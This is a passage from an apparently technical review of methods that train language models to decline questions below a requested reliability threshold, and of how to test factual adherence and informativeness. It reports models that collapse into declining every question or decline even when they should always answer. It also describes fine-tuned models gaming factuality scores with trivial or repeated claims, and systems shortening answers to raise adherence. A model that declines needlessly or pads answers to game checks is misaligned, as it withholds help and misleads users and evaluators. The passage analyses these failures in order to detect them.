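| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | −1 | 0.1 / −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 / −99 | −19 | 0.01 / −0.99 | −0.19 |

The better decision in every row is the same under the bounded version, but its advantage is much smaller at high thresholds. At 0.9, a wrong decision loses a tenth as many points as before, so the training signal is also weaker.

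### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues train a separate model for each error penalty, so no single model has to adapt to different thresholds. They call this method reinforced hesitation. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained with no penalty was right on 84% of the puzzles it answered, compared with 95% for a penalty of 1 and above 99% for a penalty of 10. The model trained with a penalty of 1 was more likely to decline hard puzzles, declining about 60% of them and only 10% of the easy ones.

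They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems. The table gives percentages of all problems, except in the last column.

| Training penalty | Equivalent threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy on answered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 |
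| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8 |

The five models are less specialised than one would expect from their training penalties. The model trained with a penalty of 1 scores best of the five at penalties of 1, 2 and 5. Of the other four, only those trained with penalties of 0 and 10 beat it at their own penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence, then compared that confidence directly with the threshold to decide whether to answer. The specialists did as well as this method when errors carried no penalty and better at every other penalty, most clearly at the high ones. This is the best evidence so far that training a model to decide whether to answer can work better than applying a threshold outside the model.

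A developer can also use the specialists in sequence, asking the most cautious first and passing the question to the next whenever a model declines. On MATH, this answered 90% of problems correctly with an average of 1.6 queries, but it answered the other 10% wrongly, so it was less reliable than the cautious models alone. Asking one model again until it answers has a similar effect. On the puzzles, allowing the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts cut declines from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. The remaining outcomes, mostly errors, rose from 3% to 7%, so accuracy on answered puzzles fell from about 96% to 93%. Users can also repeat a request by pressing "try again" after a decline, so a developer who promises a level of reliability has to include repeated requests when measuring it.

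### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for every level a user might request is expensive, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH, drawing the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. This model's abstention rate rose with the penalty, but varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the models trained with one penalty each. A model trained only with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the one trained with varied penalties. The researchers infer that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training and that the model learned a policy suited to the average.

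Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied prompts that split the decision into steps, found an even weaker response to the threshold in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with the original, unbounded penalty and thresholds drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model's abstention rate hardly changed with *t*. It declined some problems even at a threshold of 0, where it should always answer, and often scored below an ordinarily trained model as a result. They concluded that random thresholds make the optimisation too noisy for a model to learn one coherent strategy. These experiments were preliminary, and the reported results stop after 60 training steps.

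The team then moved the threshold back outside the model. They trained the model to state a confidence *c* with each answer, which a program compares with *t*. To reward the stated confidence, they averaged the bounded reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The program gives the answer at every threshold up to *c*, so a correct answer earns

$$\int_0^c (1-t)\,dt=c-\frac{c^2}{2}$$

and an error earns $-c^2/2$. (Their version is twice this, which changes nothing.) If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is $pc-c^2/2$, which is highest when *c* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Each attempt also teaches it about every threshold at once, instead of one drawn at random.

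They tried a second source of confidence that needs no extra text. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward as the model writes. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the chance that the answer is correct.

Both methods worked on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, and the critic did so with 0.88. The original model's stated confidence scored 0.72 and GPT-5's scored 0.71. The trained models solved as many problems as one trained only for correctness. On SimpleQA's factual questions, which were unlike anything in the training, the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.56 to 0.70. Stated confidence also differed from observed accuracy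 by about 46 percentage points, because the model was right only 6% of the time. A user who asked that model for a reliability of 0.75 would have received far less without a correction fitted on similar questions.

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to answers with several claims, which none of the other work in this section does. The model gives a confidence for each step of its solution, but training checks only whether the final answer is right, so the reward needs a single confidence for the whole solution. Multiplying the step confidences can hide overconfidence in bad steps. Ten steps at 0.8 each give 0.11, which is suitably low for a wrong solution, even though 0.8 is far too high for the bad steps. If the reward uses the lowest step confidence instead, the model has to give at least one step a low number when the solution is wrong. Using the lowest confidence worked better than multiplying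 for judging single steps, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.74. A program can then highlight the steps whose confidence is below the user's level.

### How the threshold gets lost in training

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of thresholds in the prompt to one operation in the training algorithm. Wu and colleagues had used GRPO, which samples a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting number, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

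Suppose that six of eight replies are correct and two are wrong, and that a correct reply receives a reward of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, an error receives −1 and the average reward is 0.5, so correct replies are 0.5 above average and errors are 1.5 below. At a threshold of 0.9, an error receives −9 and the average is −1.5, so correct replies are 2.5 above average and errors are 7.5 below. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73 in both cases, so the heavier penalty has no effect.

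The same happens in groups that contain declines and only one other outcome. Whatever the threshold, a group of declines and errors encourages declining, and a group of declines and correct answers encourages answering. The threshold should determine which effect is stronger, but after the division neither effect depends on it.

Only groups with all three outcomes keep some information about *t*. For example, in a group with four correct replies, two errors and two declines, the average reward is 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5, so declining is worse than average. At a threshold of 0.9, the average is −1.75, so declining is better than average. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

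Their method, RLEC, keeps the subtraction and drops the division. That brings back the problem of huge penalties, so they scale the rewards by a power of $1-t$:

| Outcome | Reward | At *t* = 0.9, *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $(1-t)^b$ | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | $-t(1-t)^{b-1}$ | −9 | −2.85 | −0.9 |
| Declined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting *b* to 0 gives the original reward, and setting it to 1 gives the bounded one. For any *b*, answering earns $(1-t)^{b-1}(p-t)$ on average, so the break-even point stays at $p = t$. During training, *b* rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the early penalties are large enough to teach the model to distinguish thresholds and the later ones are small enough to keep training stable.

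He and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time. When they restored the division, the abstention rates at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became almost identical. Doubling the number of replies per question in Wu and colleagues' method didn't help either. With *b* fixed at 0, the rates separated early but fluctuated sharply; at 0.5, they separated only after about 400 steps; and at 1, they hardly separated at all. So the bounded reward, though equivalent in theory, failed to teach the threshold when used alone.

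The case for the schedule is weaker than the case for dropping the division. In the final tests, fixed values of 0 and 0.5 met the requested levels at least as well as the schedule. He and colleagues chose the schedule because it best preserved accuracy when the model had to answer everything. This was most visible on AIME 2024, where the model scored 19.8% with the schedule and 16.3% and 15.6% with the fixed values. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each gap is about one problem.

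### What RLEC achieved

The training used two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems, and the other half came from a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs. This version sometimes leaves out the paragraphs needed for the answer. The threshold was 0 for a tenth of the examples and a random two-decimal number up to 0.90 for the rest.

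As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. He and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this is the first time one model has been successfully trained to follow such targets. The model responded to the threshold much more than models in earlier attempts did, but its average accuracy of 81% at the 0.9 threshold was still below the 90% requested.

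Results also differ widely between subjects, which the average does not show. The table shows how far accuracy fell below the requested level, averaged over ten levels from 0 to 0.9, with no credit for exceeding a level. The score is the average bounded reward over the same levels. A model that always declines scores 0.

| Benchmark | Shortfall, 4B | Shortfall, 30B | Score, 4B | Score, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
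| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.477 | 0.504 |
| MATH-500 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.258 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.262 | 0.336 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.157 | 0.072 | −0.016 | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 0.259 | 0.209 | −0.048 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 0.381 | 0.368 | −0.107 | −0.132 |

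RLEC does well on mathematics and on questions about supplied text, which resemble its training data. On the two tests of factual recall, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. People most want a reliability control for questions like these, but the training set contained none that relied on memory alone. The obvious next experiment is to add some.

Three of the four baselines hardly responded to *t*: ordinary training for correctness, Wu and colleagues' method with the threshold in the prompt, and TruthRL, which uses a fixed penalty of 1. The fourth, RLCR, uses the same kind of reward as Wu and colleagues' alternative to train the model to state its confidence, and a program then applies the threshold. With a 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC had a smaller shortfall than RLCR over all questions pooled (0.001 versus 0.025) and a higher score (0.261 versus 0.236).

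At 4 billion parameters, RLCR scored higher than RLEC, 0.235 compared with 0.214, but its pooled shortfall was also larger, 0.090 compared with 0.013. The difference in shortfall probably arises because He and colleagues count a model's accuracy as 0 at any level where it answers nothing. A model that meets every level up to 0.8 and declines everything at 0.9 therefore has a shortfall of 0.9/10, or 0.090. RLCR has this value on four of the eight benchmarks as well as overall. If this explanation is right, the smaller RLCR model gave no answers at 0.9 rather than unreliable ones. RLEC's shortfall of 0.090 on AIME may have the same cause.

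The two methods also made about the same number of errors when they answered the same share of questions, so RLEC's advantage is in controlling when the model answers rather than in detecting wrong answers. RLEC responded to changes of 0.01 in the threshold, whereas RLCR's stated confidences had only one decimal place. The comparison didn't include correcting RLCR's scores with a calibration set, which a developer could also do.

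TruthRL is the only model in the comparison with a fixed error penalty, and He and colleagues trained no separate models for other thresholds, so the results don't show whether one RLEC model can match Mohamadi and colleagues' separate ones. The test on unseen thresholds covers only 0.91 to 0.95, just above the training range, and uses AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. In that range, the model continued to decline more often as the threshold rose, with no abrupt change. Training covered every two-decimal threshold below 0.91, so no test there required the model to handle a threshold between ones it had trained on. He and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

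### Learning from examples of the right decision

Moon tested such gaps using supervised training instead of rewards. In his main experiment, he added a small set of trainable weights to the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and trained them on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared four times, once with no rule, once with an instruction never to abstain, and once each with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. For the two thresholds, the example reply was the model's own answer if its corrected P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

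The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. It was also tested at three thresholds not used in training, and answered 17% of questions at 0.3, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. Lowering the threshold should never reduce the number of answers, but the model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. On 14.6% of questions, it declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one.

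Moon suggests that the model failed to interpolate between two trained thresholds. Training at one of them, 0.9, taught the model very little about when to answer and when to decline, because only 3.3% of the examples at that threshold contained an answer. The model could match nearly all of these examples by declining whenever it saw 0.9.

The learned caution also depended on the prompt's wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions the model answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to 93–94%. When the prompt stated the rule as point penalties equivalent to thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, the model answered 32–42% of questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

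A second version trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 did better. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at the unseen 0.75, and only 0.1% of questions had a reversal. It scored above always declining at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75, and the request for brevity again raised the share of questions it answered to 93%. It also failed a test that Moon had fixed beforehand, because at every unseen threshold its decisions matched those of an external threshold at a neighbouring trained level at least as well as those of one at the same level. This version had 50% more training examples and was trained only once, so the extra thresholds may not fully explain the improvement.

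Qwen2.5-7B had more encouraging results. It was trained only at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but when tested at 0.75 it scored 0.088 points per question more than it would have by always declining, while the untrained version scored 0.054 less. It was confident about more of the questions than the previous model, so 29% of its training examples at 0.9 contained an answer. Those examples may have helped it learn when to answer at a high threshold, though this result also comes from one run, on 500 questions.

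For OLMo 3, the external threshold still worked better than the model trained at two thresholds. The external threshold gained 0.112 points per question at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.079 at 0.6, while the trained model gained about 60% and 20% as much, respectively. The external threshold used the same corrected P(True) scores that supplied the training examples, so training lost some of the information in those scores.

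### Telling the failures apart

People can easily mistake a model that always declines for a careful one. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model came to decline everything under a penalty of 20, equivalent to a threshold of 0.95. It is hard for a model to recover from this state, because a group that contains only declines has equal rewards and therefore no advantages to learn from. Che and colleagues (2026), whom Moon cites, found that reinforcement learning can collapse in this way when the model can decline.

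A model may be right to answer few questions at a high threshold, but if it also declines nearly all of them at low thresholds, that is a sign it declines too often. The developer can then make the model answer the questions it declined and check how many it gets right. It is also worth training for a while before giving up. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model declined 97% of easy puzzles at step 80 but only 10% by step 300.

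A model that ignores *t* abstains about as often at 0.1 as at 0.9, but it can still get a good average score. RLEC with *b* fixed at 1 barely distinguished between thresholds, yet it scored 0.198, compared with 0.167 for ordinary training, presumably because it had learned to decline some questions it was likely to get wrong at every threshold. Declining at a threshold of 0, as Wu and colleagues' model did, is another sign that a model is applying the same level of caution to every request.

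Learning a fixed idea of difficulty is harder to detect, because the model does decline questions it is more likely to get wrong. Moon checked for this by training another copy of OLMo 3 to answer the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B was most confident. This copy chose which questions to answer about as well as the copy trained on OLMo 3's own confidence. He concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are generally hard, not which ones it could answer itself. Qwen2.5-7B, however, did choose better when it learned from its own confidence.

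An easier check is to add to the prompt a paragraph that contains the answer. A model that estimates its chance of being correct should then answer, whereas one that reacts to how obscure the question looks may still decline. RLEC trains on HotpotQA with relevant paragraphs sometimes missing, which rewards the model for attending to the available evidence and may help prevent this failure.

### Capacity or training signal

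According to He and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues think a single model lacks the capacity to perform well under every penalty. In a later version of their paper, Mohamadi and colleagues are more cautious and say that getting a single model to follow every penalty is "an open optimization problem". The difference matters to developers because a larger model would fix a lack of capacity but not a weak training signal.

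The evidence suggests that some models ignored the threshold entirely because of the training signal, not because they lacked capacity. A model with 4 billion parameters behaved differently at different thresholds when He and colleagues dropped the division, but not when they restored it, although its capacity was the same in both cases. Moon's version with four thresholds also supports this explanation, since a small set of added weights was enough to make nearly all of OLMo 3's decisions consistent in *t*.

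However, the division can't explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' single model responded so weakly, because they trained it with Dr. GRPO, a variant that, as He and colleagues note, already omits the division. Extreme penalties are also an unlikely cause, since Mohamadi and colleagues' penalties stopped at 10. The length of training may be a better explanation. They trained for 150 steps, while RLEC trained for about 590 (five passes through 30,000 questions, at 256 questions per step), and its results at different thresholds diverged only about halfway through. Both studies used the same learning rate and number of replies per question, although their models and questions differed.

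Training Mohamadi and colleagues' single model for 600 steps would test this. Testing whether capacity limits a single model requires specialists for several thresholds and one RLEC model, all trained from the same starting model on the same questions for the same number of steps. If the single model matches the specialists at 4 billion parameters, capacity isn't the limit. If it falls short at 4 billion but matches them at 30 billion, capacity becomes the more likely explanation. Comparing RLEC alone at the two sizes can't settle this, because the larger model also stores more knowledge.

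A developer could also train a single model to copy the specialists' decisions, which removes the noise of learning from rewards. If the model can copy them but doesn't learn the same behaviour through reinforcement learning, the problem is the training signal. If the large model can learn to copy them but the small one can't, the small model lacks the capacity.

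## Measuring adherence against informativeness

Whichever method a developer uses, a tester has to measure how often the answers meet the requested level and how much they still tell the user. For questions with one short answer, the tester needs little more than an answer key. Long answers are harder to test because the tester has to judge every claim and decide what counts as information. The examples below use the share reading, under which a level of 0.9 requires at least 90% of an answer's claims to be correct. For the no-error reading, the tester can use the same data to find the proportion of answers with no false claim and compare it with 1−α.

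### How automatic claim checking works

The usual way of checking long answers comes from FActScore. Min and colleagues first paid freelancers to break biographies into atomic claims and paid others to check each claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. When two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the text. The team then automated the process.

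An automatic checker splits the text into short statements that make sense on their own, so in "she moved there in 1911" it replaces "she" and "there" with the person's name and the place. It then retrieves evidence for each statement from Wikipedia or a web search. A language model compares each statement with the evidence and labels the statement supported, contradicted or not supported. Most scores combine the last two labels.

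Each step can introduce errors. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several checkers on the same 380 model responses. SAFE found an average of 94 claims per response, VeriScore 34 and FastFact 17. Splitting a sentence into claims can also change its meaning.

The evidence may be incomplete, and annotators also make mistakes. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked unsupported. Five were matters of opinion, three were labelling errors, one was irrelevant and one traced back to a mistake in Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the score, including that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source never contradicts itself.

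Outside biographies, people often disagree about whether a claim is true. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One claim was about what "most states" say about the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. Some of an automatic judge's apparent errors are actually errors in the human labels. When a fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that the *NewsBench* judge had labeled false and the experts had labeled true, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of cases.

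Checking claims one at a time is also slow. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) note that it can take more than 100 seconds per response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass.

### Why wrong verdicts matter more at strict levels

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic score. That figure describes a model's average score, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Suppose 80% of all claims are true, and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones. It accepts 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80 of the claims, which matches the true share. But an answer with ten true claims has all ten accepted only 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). At a requested level of 1.0, the tester would record the other 40% of these perfect answers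 as failures. At 0.8, an answer passes even if the checker wrongly rejects two of its claims, so only about 1% of the perfect answers would fail.

Wang and colleagues measured the errors in single verdicts. They matched claims that people had already checked to the sentences those claims came from, which gave 5,020 sentences. About 80% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would be right that often. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on supported and unsupported sentences and gives guessing a score of 50%.

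With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy over three datasets was 54% for SAFE, 59% for FastFact, and about 65% for both VeriScore and the team's own checker, ElementCheck. VeriFastScore, which uses its own trained model, reached 58%. The best result was 70%, for ElementCheck with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures exclude sentences for which a checker gave no verdict. FastFact with GPT-4o-mini gave a verdict on only 44% of sentences, and a false claim that the checker overlooks can't lower the score.

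ElementCheck checks each simple sentence as a whole. For complex sentences, it checks each link between two named things separately, then runs a new search for any link it couldn't settle. The table gives the success rates of several versions on the 5,020 sentences. The last three columns apply these rates to an answer with ten claims, assuming errors are independent.

| Checker | Accepts supported sentences | Rejects unsupported sentences | Ten true claims pass at 0.8 | Ten true claims pass at 1.0 | Eight true, two false pass at 1.0 |
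|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check with ten search results, GPT-4o-mini | 94.5% | 16.1% | 99% | 57% | 45% |
| The same, with a second search where unsure | 88.9% | 52.0% | 91% | 31% | 9% |
| Full ElementCheck, GPT-4o-mini | 86.5% | 56.1% | 86% | 24% | 6% |
| Full ElementCheck, GPT-5.1 | 67.0% | 79.8% | 31% | 2% | 0.2% |

At a level of 1.0, the most lenient checker passes an answer with two false claims nearly as often as a perfect one. The strictest checker rejects almost every answer, including perfect ones. The lenient checker got worse when given twenty search results instead of ten, rejecting only 11% of unsupported sentences. Single claims may be easier to judge than whole sentences, so these calculations may be too pessimistic. But an adherence rate for 1.0, like the 24% in the biography experiment by Gong and colleagues, depends heavily on the checker.

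A tester can correct an average for these errors. If the checker wrongly rejects a share $a$ of true claims and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of false ones, and it accepts a share $m$ of all claims, then the true share is

$$q=\frac{m-b}{1-a-b}.$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ come from a hand-checked sample of the output of the system under test. Adherence has no such formula, because it also depends on how the false claims are spread over the answers. For adherence, people should recheck the answers where changing one or two verdicts could change whether the answer meets the required reliability, along with a random sample of the others.

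### Average factuality and adherence

Even with a perfect checker, a system can score well on average and still adhere poorly to the level a user sets. If half of its answers are fully correct and the other half are 80% correct, the answers are 90% correct on average, but only half of them meet a level of 90%. If every answer were 89% correct, the average would hardly change, but no answer would meet that level.

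The right measure depends on how the answers are used. Average accuracy suits someone who collects facts from a thousand answers into a database, but a patient who reads one answer needs that particular answer to meet the target. Adherence also counts small and large shortfalls the same, so a tester should report how far the failing answers fall below the target. If the target is 0.9, answers at 0.88 and 0.3 both fail, but they need different fixes.

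### The effect of length

Adherence also changes with the number of claims, even if the model is equally accurate on every claim. At a level of 0.9, an answer may contain one error for every full ten claims, so an answer with fewer than ten claims must contain no errors. The table shows how often answers meet this level at three per-claim accuracies, assuming errors are independent.

| Claims in the answer | Errors allowed | 85% accurate | 90% accurate | 95% accurate |
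|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 0 | 44% | 59% | 77% |
| 9 | 0 | 23% | 39% | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 54% | 74% | 91% |
| 20 | 2 | 40% | 68% | 92% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 58% | 99% |

If each claim has a 90% chance of being correct, adherence is 90% for a one-claim answer, 59% for five claims and 74% for ten. Adherence jumps from 39% at nine claims to 74% at ten only because an answer needs at least ten claims before it can contain an error and still adhere. Two checkers can therefore report very different adherence for the same text if one splits it into nine claims and the other into ten.

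Chance matters less for very long answers, and compliance depends on whether the accuracy per claim is above or below the requested level. Long answers nearly always comply at 95% accuracy and rarely do at 85%.

A system that shortens its answers from five claims to one would raise its adherence from 59% to 90% without making its claims any more accurate. To rule this out, testers need to compare answers of matched length, as in the HALT experiments. They should also report the number of claims per answer with every adherence rate.

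### What counts as information

Informativeness has no standard definition, and every common measure has an easy way to inflate it.

| Measure | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|
| All claims, right or wrong | invent more claims |
| Correct claims | add trivial claims or repeat true ones |
| Correct claims per word | state one fact briefly |
| Share of the original draft kept | start from a short or padded draft |
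| Recall against a target number of facts | add trivial claims until the target is met |
| Recall against a list of reference facts | write at great length |
| Judged helpfulness | write in the style the judge prefers |

Gong and colleagues define informativeness in two ways. Their introduction defines it as the number of correct claims divided by the length of the output, while their metrics section defines it as the total number of claims, correct or not. These definitions can rank answers in opposite orders. The botanist's draft biography had six claims, four of them correct. If the draft is 30 words long, it has 0.13 correct claims per word. "She was a Scottish botanist" has two correct claims in five words, or 0.4 per word. The draft scores higher on total claims, but the short version has three times as many correct claims per word. The paper's discussion of results refers to the number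 of facts mentioned, which fits the second definition.

When two systems are equally factual, it matters less whether we count all claims or only the correct ones. If 90% of each system's claims are correct, the system with more claims also has more correct claims. This is one reason to compare systems at matched factuality.

Mohri and Hashimoto measure the share of the original claims that their filter keeps. This measure works for comparing filters on the same drafts, but it misleads when systems start from different drafts. A system that keeps all five claims in its draft scores 100%, while one that keeps 25 of 50 claims scores only 50%. The measure also counts the removal of a false claim as a loss.

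Recall measures how much of what an answer should contain is there. The simplest version, which Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, quote from earlier work, compares the number of correct claims $S$ with a target number $K$:

$$R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right).$$

With a target of $K = 20$ claims, an answer with 60 correct claims scores no higher than one with 20. Dejl and colleagues object that a suitable $K$ is hard to choose and that the score doesn't show which facts are missing. In the original version, $K$ was the median number of claims that a group of models wrote. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) point out in *Beyond Precision* that this makes the target depend on the models under test.

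Both teams instead check the answer against facts from outside sources. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. Facts with higher ratings count for more. If the two ratings are weighted equally, a fact with two 5s counts eight times as much as one with a 2 for relevance and a 1 for importance. A biography that omits what made its subject famous loses much more of its score than one that omits a cousin's name.

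Dejl and colleagues compared three ways to find facts missing from an answer. The most thorough method checks whether each claim in the answer implies each reference fact, and whether each fact implies each claim. It also compares the reference facts with one another. For 20 claims and 50 reference facts, this takes 4,450 comparisons. Asking a language model directly what the answer covers and leaves out worked surprisingly well in comparison, but it was less robust and its results were harder to interpret.

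Longer answers tend to have higher recall, so recall is useful only alongside factuality. On 200 questions from LongFact, Jafari and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered 44.4% of the reference facts and GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6%. But Gemini wrote about 8.1 claims per reference fact and GPT-4o-mini 5.2, and the evidence supported only 28.6% of Gemini's claims, compared with 38.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. Gemini's two-point advantage in recall is too small to make up for its ten-point deficit in factuality.

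A judge's ratings of helpfulness, such as those used for resampled answers, cover more of what users value but depend on the judge's preferences. Empty phrases might also sway automatic scorers. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests this by adding sentences without factual content to summaries, including one that asserts that the summary agrees with the document. Testers can run the same test on their own judge and checker before relying on the scores.

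### Trivial and repeated claims

Trivial claims are the most serious problem because they raise both the share of claims that are correct and the number of correct claims. A system could meet almost any required level of reliability by adding claims such as "She was a person," which is certain to be true.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that padding can greatly raise a model's FActScore. They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to fill biographies with obvious statements, and another to repeat easy facts in different words. The ordinary model scored 54%, the copy trained on obvious statements 83%, and the copy trained on repetition 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82% after training on obvious statements.

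In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added filler sentences. With enough filler, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their correction, CORE, selects which claims count before the checker gives its verdicts. It drops a claim if another selected claim implies it, so "he was an astronaut on Apollo 11" makes "he was an astronaut" redundant. It also excludes claims that follow from statements true of nearly anyone, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim more weight the less predictable it is from those statements. Among the sets that satisfy these rules, it picks the one with the largest total weight.

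With CORE, the ordinary model's score fell only from 54% to 50%, but the copy with obvious statements fell from 83% to 36%, the one with repeated facts from 78% to 22%, and GPT-2 from 82% to below 1%. CORE depends on a language model to recognise which claims imply others, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every trick. It is still a practical safeguard, and a tester should apply it before measuring adherence or informativeness.

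### Running the test

Before collecting any answers, the tester should write down which interpretation of the reliability level applies, which checker and measure of information to use, and how to treat abstentions. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to choose whichever combination favours the new system. Moon fixed his main hypotheses and tests before his main experiment. He also found that 86 of his 1,000 main questions overlapped with the models' published training data, and that leaving them out didn't change his conclusions.

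Every system then answers the same questions at several levels, such as 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and once with no level in the request. Because the questions are the same, differences between levels can't come from question difficulty. For methods that answer or decline, reusing the questions also allows the check for reversed decisions described earlier.

For each level, the tester records the abstention rate, the average share of correct claims, adherence and the number of correct claims per question. Plotting the average share against the number of correct claims gives a curve for each system, with one point per level. If one system's curve lies above the other's throughout, that system gives more accurate answers for any amount of information. If the curves cross, which system is better depends on how reliable the user needs the answers to be.

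Systems should be compared at settings where they are equally factual, even if the requested levels differ. If one system must be set to 1.0 to be as accurate as another is at 0.9, its labels are wrong. This shows up as poor adherence to the requested level, and a developer can fix it by relabelling the settings as described earlier. A poor curve is a worse fault, because relabelling can't give the user more correct claims at the same accuracy.

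Testers should also split results by difficulty. In Min and colleagues' data, the share of correct claims in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. A test set with more famous people therefore makes any system look better. For biographies, a tester could use Jiang and colleagues' set of 1,024 people, sampled evenly from four bands of popularity.

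Abstentions need a separate count because FActScore excludes them, while Emmenegger and colleagues, among others, count them as error-free. Suppose a system declines 40 of 100 questions and 30 of its 60 answers meet the level. Its adherence is 30% if abstentions count as failures, 50% if they are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. Reporting all three counts (40 declined, 30 met the level, 30 missed it) lets readers apply the rule that suits their use.

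### How many questions

Many biography tests use the 183 people from FActScore. If 80% of 183 answers comply, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points either side. Splitting the people into four equal groups by popularity leaves about 46 in each, and a group's interval can extend up to 14 points either side.

A test with separate questions for each system needs about 900 questions per system to detect a real difference of five points, say 80% against 85%. That many questions gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Near 50%, where results vary more, the test needs about 1,560 per system.

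Asking both systems the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because those on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference. If the systems have different outcomes on 15% of questions (one succeeds alone on 10% and the other on 5%), about 470 questions are enough to detect the five-point difference. If they have different outcomes on 25%, detecting the same difference takes about 780. With 183 shared questions and different outcomes on 15%, the smallest difference a test could reliably detect is about eight points.

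A tester can use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for any of these measures. The tester draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the difference between the systems. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Moon used 2,000 repetitions and kept the same resampled questions across models and conditions. Resampling questions rather than single claims is important because errors cluster within answers, so resampling claims usually makes the interval too narrow.

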